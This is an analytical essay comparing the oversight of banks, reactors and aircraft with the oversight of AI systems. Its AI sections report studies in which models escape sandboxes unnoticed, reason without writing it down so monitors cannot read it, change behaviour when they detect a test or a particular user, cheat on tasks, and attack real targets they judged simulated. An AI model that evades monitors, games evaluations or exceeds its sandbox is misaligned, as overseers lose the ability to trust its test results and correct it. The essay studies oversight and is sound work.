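Smaller losses of capacity seem to have smaller effects. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) describes a study which found that after bank supervisors closed field offices, nearby banks borrowed more relative to their capital, especially when the closure made the supervisors' drive longer. A supervisor who visits often can notice things that don't appear in the accounts, such as whether a bank's managers seem competent. Shin's *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* found that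 when the pandemic forced examiners to work remotely, banks far from a field office took more risk than banks close to one. This is weaker evidence than the Little Rock move, because the pandemic may have affected remote places differently in other ways.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

The Little Rock office lost its staff by accident, but governments can also reduce an overseer's capacity on purpose. The US government has been doing this to both bank supervision and nuclear regulation.

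In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, by then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that her division in Washington would shrink by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Most of the Fed's examiners work for its regional banks, so this was not a 30 percent cut in examiners. The Fed also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. The same month, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to limit when examiners could formally criticise a bank.

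Supporters of letting examiners object only to likely financial harm can point to Silicon Valley Bank, whose examiners might have got to the ruinous bonds sooner with fewer procedural complaints to write up. But poor procedures are often visible before any loss is, and an examiner under that limit would have had trouble objecting to JPMorgan's new VaR model in January 2012.

According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with growing risks from AI.

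In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reorganise its staff and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also reduced the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had warned about containment in 1966, to the minimum the law requires. In June 2025 the President dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. The NRC's chairman has since defended plans for fewer inspections.

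With fewer staff and inspections, an overseer probably detects less. A higher threshold for criticism doesn't affect detection, but it makes it harder to act on what examiners find. A licensing deadline weakens both detection and action, but only if it leaves reviewers too little time.

It is too early to know how much harm, if any, the changes will do. None is as drastic as leaving two people to supervise 500 thrifts, and some of the work regulators are dropping may have been useless. But an absence of trouble so far is not very reassuring. In the Little Rock case, the extra risk kept growing for two years before outsiders looked. If banks responded to the Fed's cuts at the same pace, the effect would still be growing at the end of 2028. Nuclear accidents are so rare that even a large increase in risk might not show up for decades.

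### What looks obvious afterwards

The table of missed warnings probably makes the overseers look worse than they were. People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave two groups the same evidence about a city's risk of flooding. They asked the first group whether the city should pay for a precaution, and 24 percent thought the risk justified it. They told the second group that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, then asked whether the city had been negligent. In that group, 57 percent said the flood had been likely enough to make the city negligent.

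Members of a public inquiry are in the same position as the second group. They also search backwards from the disaster, and the longer they search, the earlier the first warning they are likely to find. Shipman's interval in the table is six months, counted from when a colleague reported her suspicions. It would be 13 years if counted from when a statistical test could first have raised an alarm, and 22 years if counted from his conviction for forging prescriptions. All three starting points are defensible, but few people would have taken the conviction as a sign that he was a murderer.

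Inquiries also study institutions that failed and ignore those that survived similar warnings. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings, while similar banks typically had around ten each, and nearly all of them survived. If one of those banks had collapsed, an investigator could have written a convincing account of ten ignored warnings.

This can be misleading. Suppose that 100 nuclear plants each report 30 unusual incidents a year, and that there is one serious accident among them every ten years, so that there are 30,000 reports for each accident. After the accident, investigators will very probably find a report that described the problem in advance, but the engineer who filed it away had to judge it alongside 29,999 others.

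Selection also affects which kinds of failure appear in the table. Governments hold inquiries after explosions and bankruptcies, but rarely because a regulator has declined slowly over many years, unless the decline ends in disaster. Slow harm that nobody discovered is missing from the table. The record is therefore likely to exaggerate how often weak oversight ends in a sudden crisis, and we can't use it to estimate how many weak overseers avoided one by luck.

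Hindsight bias doesn't account for all of the evidence. The memo about interrupting emergency cooling was written before the Three Mile Island accident, and the death rates at Bristol were recorded before the inquiry there. Some of the people who gave these warnings also predicted at the time what would happen, which is different from an investigator picking an incident out of a file afterwards. The Little Rock study avoids most of these problems because Kandrac and Schlusche chose the thrifts by location and included the ones that survived.

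### How strong the case for gradual decline is

It seems fairly safe to conclude that a sudden disaster is poor evidence of a sudden loss of oversight. In all nine cases, somebody had relevant information months or years before the disaster or discovery, and the crisis revealed an existing weakness. Even a large allowance for hindsight would shorten these intervals but not change the conclusion.

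The evidence that capacity had been fading is weaker. It is good for the AEC in the 1960s and reasonable for financial supervision before 2008. In both cases, the overseers' capacity grew little or not at all while the work they oversaw grew and became more complicated. For Bristol, Shipman and Fukushima, it would be more accurate to say that the overseers never had the capacity others assumed. I expect this is common, because people tend to assume that a body with "safety" or "supervision" in its name is providing oversight.

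The best single piece of evidence supports sudden loss, but only one case is that clear. In that case, an unusual event removed three quarters of a division at once. Such events are at least easier to foresee than a gradual decline, and the president of the Little Rock bank did foresee this one.

Gradual decline is harder to spot because hardly anyone measures capacity from year to year. Regulators could measure it by adding applications with deliberate mistakes to the real ones and counting how many their reviewers catch. A few dozen a year would cost little compared with a reactor review, and would reveal a serious decline within a few years, even without an accident.

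## What changes when the specialist is an AI system

A company can test the overseers of its AI systems with thousands of planted examples of bad behaviour in an afternoon, while a nuclear regulator could test its reviewers with only a few dozen planted mistakes a year. The company can also rerun the same system with one detail changed. Overseers of people have rarely had such good tools. But AI systems are also improving faster than surgeons or reactors ever did, and some behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

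### A gap that keeps growing

Surgeons will operate in much the same way after the two years a hospital board takes to learn to read their results, but a city council that spends two years learning about its AI ambulance system may find that the supplier has replaced the system several times. METR's original study found that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). At that pace, the tasks would have become six times as long in the year and a half that Daniel Ford spent questioning the AEC's experts.

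To keep up with AI systems, companies now use other AI systems to monitor them. The monitor reads the actions a system takes, and often the reasoning it writes while planning them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, explains this method in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to set out how such oversight might degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

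A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't be used to check reasoning the model doesn't write down. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. Some of these figures are from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

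AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, but it still refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. A newer model that AISI did not identify escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

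### Half a billion transcripts

Volume is a problem even when each case is easy to judge. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during three cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error gave them real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for other cases. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read and wrote, but missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January.

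Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, a person would need about 380 working years to read them, so human review seems impractical. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a reviewer that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all four.

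### No licence to lose

A doctor who harms a patient can lose their licence, salary and reputation, which gives most doctors a reason to be careful. No regulator can strike an AI system off a register, but a court can make its developer pay, and the developer can retrain or withdraw the system. Liability therefore still has some effect, though it acts through the company and may take years. Compared with a doctor's advice, AI advice is closer to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the expert can say anything without penalty.

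A developer that finds a fault in a model can change the model once and then replace every copy, whereas a hospital that finds its surgeons too eager to operate has to persuade them one by one. But it is hard for the developer to find out whether the change worked outside the tests used to check it.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* means that an AI system recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's 2026 tests. These figures can't be used to measure a rise, because they come from different tests and a model can consider the possibility without voicing a suspicion. Still, testers can probably no longer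 assume that a model treats the scenario as real.

This matters only if the suspicion changes what the model does. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of tests. If n tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate in real use is below about:

3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognises none of 3,000 tests (r = 0), the limit is 1 in 1,000, the same as for a new drug that 3,000 people have taken without liver failure. If it recognises nine tests in ten (r = 0.9), the limit rises to 1 in 100, and the tester needs 30,000 tests to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. Running more tests is cheap, but the tester also has to know r to work out how many are needed.

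Anthropic has tried to count the cases in which a model's sense of being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator reviews each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far that sense shaped an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43 percent of transcripts, while three earlier models scored that high in 32 to 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to discount good results.

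It is not obvious whether AI systems behave better or worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one. Stating a true purpose and stating a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

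*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With the line added, cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The line revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

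Models also respond to who is asking. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and elsewhere, gave models identical tasks under 280 user identities for *User awareness in frontier models*. The identities included famous AI researchers, invented colleagues with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. With a famous AI researcher as the user, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it fell by 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

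These effects are small, and nothing suggests they have hurt anyone. But an examiner who logs in under her own name may get slightly different answers from those the public gets. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the difference. Two recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in under 2 percent of cases, although the identity still changed their answers. Some older models did so far more often.

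A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

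### Banks, reactors and Volkswagens

Reactors don't respond to inspection. The acid at Davis-Besse ate into the reactor lid at the same rate whether or not an inspector was on site. The plant's owner did respond, by misleading the NRC about how well it had inspected the lid, but the NRC could have checked the steel itself.

Bank examiners have no physical equipment to inspect. A bank's risk depends on what its staff decide to hold and how they measure it, and the staff know when the examiners are coming. Lehman left some of its riskiest investments out of its stress tests, and JPMorgan's traders got a new model when the old one showed too much risk. AI companies can also influence what their examiners report. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's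 Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

Volkswagen may be the closest precedent. For years it sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators had tested the cars in good laboratories and passed them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on roads.

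Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but Zhong and colleagues think it unlikely that AI companies deliberately trained their models to respond to particular people. An investigator may therefore find no guilty engineer or incriminating code, which makes it more important to watch how a model behaves in ordinary use.

### A second opinion from a similar model

An overseer who doubts one model can ask another to check it, but a copy of the same model will probably miss the same errors. Anthropic faced this problem when Claude reviewed Claude's transcripts.

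Buying the second model from another company may help less than it seems to, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. In the Transluce study, Askell's name lowered stated confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, including models from OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies. Järviniemi and colleagues found that other developers' models behaved similarly to Mythos 5. These results don't show that monitors from different companies would miss the same attack, but they are reasons not to assume that the monitors would fail independently.

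An overseer can at least give two AI models the same work with ten thousand planted errors and count how many both miss. Overseers can't compare human experts on this scale, because two surveyors, for example, will never inspect the same ten thousand roofs.

### Running the same case twice

Researchers can rerun an AI system with one condition changed, which would be very hard to do with a surgeon. Nobody could rerun the accident at Three Mile Island with a clearer instrument panel to see whether the operators would still have cut off the water, but AISI could do something close to that with Mythos 5. The Transluce team changed only the user's identity, so it could attribute any consistent difference in the answers to that change. Most of what anyone knows about evaluation awareness comes from experiments of this kind.

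Developers can also test models on a scale that no hospital could match. The running score for surgeons needed about 150 operations and 27 deaths to detect a doubling in the odds of death. A developer can run 150 cases in minutes without hurting anyone. In one study OpenAI took roughly 100,000 public conversations, had five of its models write a new final reply to each, and used one of them, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade all the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. If a model produced no failures of some kind in 100,000 replies, and the grader was reliable, the model's rate of that failure on such conversations would probably be below 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have 3,000 failures a day.

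OpenAI was concerned that old public conversations might not contain the problems that come up today. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a test in which an unreleased model continues recent real conversations, with the users' identities removed. This is roughly like testing a car on an ordinary road. The new model sees fewer signs that it is being tested, because most of the text it reads came from real use. The method is harder to apply to agents, because the tester also has to simulate the websites and files they would use.

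Examiners can also look inside a model, as Anthropic did when it scored evaluation awareness, whereas a bank examiner can't read a trader's thoughts. But what they find there needs interpretation, and examiners can't yet be sure they have found everything relevant.

All of this requires access, which an outside overseer has only as far as the developer or the law allows. The developer can copy its model, read the model's internal activity and replay customers' conversations.

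### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, a lay overseer can trust an AI system's result without trusting the system. A *proof checker* is a program that checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Very few people can follow the argument, but anyone who can run Lean can confirm that it holds.

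The overseer still has to know what the proof establishes. Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Someone who heard only that AI had "solved Yang–Mills" might think it had earned a million-dollar prize, but the prize also requires proving that the theory has a mass gap, which OpenAI's proof left open. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. They also said, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it, something no proof checker tests for.

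Mistakes in the statement are easy to make in software as well. Suppose a manager wants a program that sorts a list of patients by age, and asks for a proof that the ages in the output never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The manager also has to require that the output contain the same patients as the input.

Two short requirements are enough to specify what a sorting program must do. A bank could ask for proof that a program never lets one customer read another's records. But nobody knows how to write "run the ambulance service well" as a theorem, and people would first have to agree on the aim.

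### Weak models guarding strong ones

*Scalable oversight* is the general name for methods meant to let people, often with AI help, supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success depends on the gap in ability. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker "Guard" and a stronger "Houdini" that tries to get something past it, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, the weaker player wins with probability:

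1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

At a gap of 400 points this is about 9 percent. But a model 400 points behind in general ability may be less far behind in a particular game. Engels and colleagues found that a model's rating in each game stays flat while the model is too weak to play properly, rises as the model becomes more capable, and flattens again once greater ability no longer helps.

They then studied *nested* oversight, in which people start with a weak model they trust and use it to check a somewhat stronger one. If that model passes, it checks the next, and so on. Each gap is smaller, but one failure anywhere breaks the chain. Whether it helps to add steps depends on how much the game favours the Guard. The table shows made-up cases with a total gap of 400 points, where the Guard starts with an advantage at every step:

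| Guard's advantage | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 200 points | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |

Each added step makes oversight worse when there is no advantage. When the advantage is large, two steps are better than one, but adding a third makes oversight slightly worse.

The success rates that Engels and colleagues calculated for nested oversight in their four games, also at a gap of 400 points, varied widely:

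| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of a false claim | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Stay hidden as the traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escalate a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

In debate the Guard argues against the false claim, and having the truth on its side apparently helps. The other three rates are close to what a chess player would score against an opponent rated 400 points higher. All four rates fall further when the system at the top is stronger.

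Even the best rate would be terrible for a check that has to work the first time. It would be less bad if the stronger model had to get past many checks. If the attempts were independent, a Guard that succeeds 10 percent of the time would have a 65 percent chance of catching the stronger model at least once in ten attempts, though this would help only if the first few attempts did no serious harm.

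In these results, the chance of success mostly falls gradually as the gap widens. However, a Guard on the lower flat stretch can improve for some time without catching anything more, so an overseer who looked only at what the Guard caught might think that oversight had suddenly become possible when the Guard reached the end of that stretch. Engels and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, so the shape of the relationship is probably more useful now than the exact percentages.

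### People checking a model's answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested human overseers rather than the AI overseers used in those games. They began with data from a 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of fact, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were more often wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. This strategy raises the score, but it doesn't catch the model's errors on subjects the person doesn't know.

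In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research.

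The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them got 73 percent of the questions right, compared with 74 percent for those without them. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time, so the participants could have done as well by accepting every answer without doing 16 hours of research.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence if you don't know where to look for a contradiction. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions would have pointed a non-expert towards the right answer.

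A score of 74 percent doesn't show what share of the errors people caught. Someone who overruled three of the 12 wrong answers, and mistakenly overruled three of the 36 right ones, would score 75 percent but have an oversight capacity of only 25 percent. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help, with an older model and no expert judges, and they warn against drawing conclusions about scalable oversight in general. The experiment can't reveal a slope or a threshold because it used one model at one level of ability. It does suggest that some lay overseers have little oversight capacity to begin with.

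### Tests that are too easy

In June 2026, METR briefly examined Mythos 5 before its release, running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on what it could do. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested had completed before, and METR could not set the limit. The results showed a minimum level of ability, but not how far above it the model was or how quickly that ability had been gained.

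METR had other evidence, including some from Anthropic, and judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. So METR's tests reached their limit while the model's abilities apparently grew at the usual pace. An overseer can lose the ability to certify models as safe from one model to the next, even without a jump in what the models can do. Harder tasks would restore that ability for a while.

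The evidence on evaluation awareness is harder to classify as gradual or sudden. Anthropic's internal readings rose from 32 to 43 percent over its last few models, which looks gradual, but the effect of peralice's added line grew from 4 percentage points to 27 in one version, which looks sudden. Both could be right, because a model that grows steadily more suspicious may start to behave differently only when its suspicion passes some level. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* listed among the limitations of the company's own safety argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

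### Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and banking

Amodei wants to model AI regulation on aviation and to place evaluators inside AI companies, as banking supervisors do in banks, while Sunstein looks to the NRC as a model. Their critics mostly object that AI is too different from those industries. According to Hatz, the European Union's AI Act instead borrowed from product safety law.

Hatz thinks the critics miss the purpose of the nuclear comparison. Many writers in her review use nuclear history in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. Toby Ord, for example, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that developers can't safely leave work on AI safety until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China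 on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex safety technology took a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing its secrets. An AI company that lets outsiders examine its models takes a similar risk.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker one for copying the NRC. A government that wants to borrow a regulator's methods needs the two fields to be alike in whatever made those methods work:

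| | Airliners | Reactors | Banks | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the thing inspected respond to inspection? | No, but the maker may | No, but the owner may | Yes | Sometimes, and the developer may too |
| How long does a finding stay current? | Years | Years | Until the bank's holdings change | Often months |
| What failures are there to learn from? | Many incidents, few crashes | Many incidents, very few core melts | Bank failures, often in clusters | Many recorded incidents, no full public count |
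| Can investigators repeat a failure? | Partly, in simulators | Partly, by computer | Hardly | Often, by rerunning the model |

Like copies of an AI model, aircraft of a given type share the same design, so a single flaw endangers the whole fleet and a single correction can fix it. After Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice in less than five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the type until Boeing had changed its flight-control software. Amodei's proposed power to block or withdraw a model would work in much the same way.

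The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the 737 MAX before it crashed. The agency left much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about the plane's software. An AI regulator with little expertise of its own would face the same pressure to delegate. Its approval would also provide less assurance if developers replaced their models every few months, unless the regulator could repeat its tests just as often.

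Nuclear regulation has a different weakness as a template for overseeing AI. Engineers can estimate the chance of a core melting by adding up the ways it could happen, because they know what the pumps and valves do, though they sometimes overlook a failure that affects several parts at once. Nobody has a comparable list of the parts of an AI model and how often each one fails. A regulator would therefore have no good way to check compliance with a rule that an AI catastrophe must be rarer than once in 10,000 years, even though the rule would sound rigorous.

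Banking is the closest match to AI on strategic behaviour, and the proposals for AI mainly borrow banking's use of resident examiners. The Basel Committee's exercise with imaginary portfolios would transfer at least as easily. A regulator could give every large developer's models the same set of unpublished cases, replace the cases often, and ask the developers for an explanation when the results differ.
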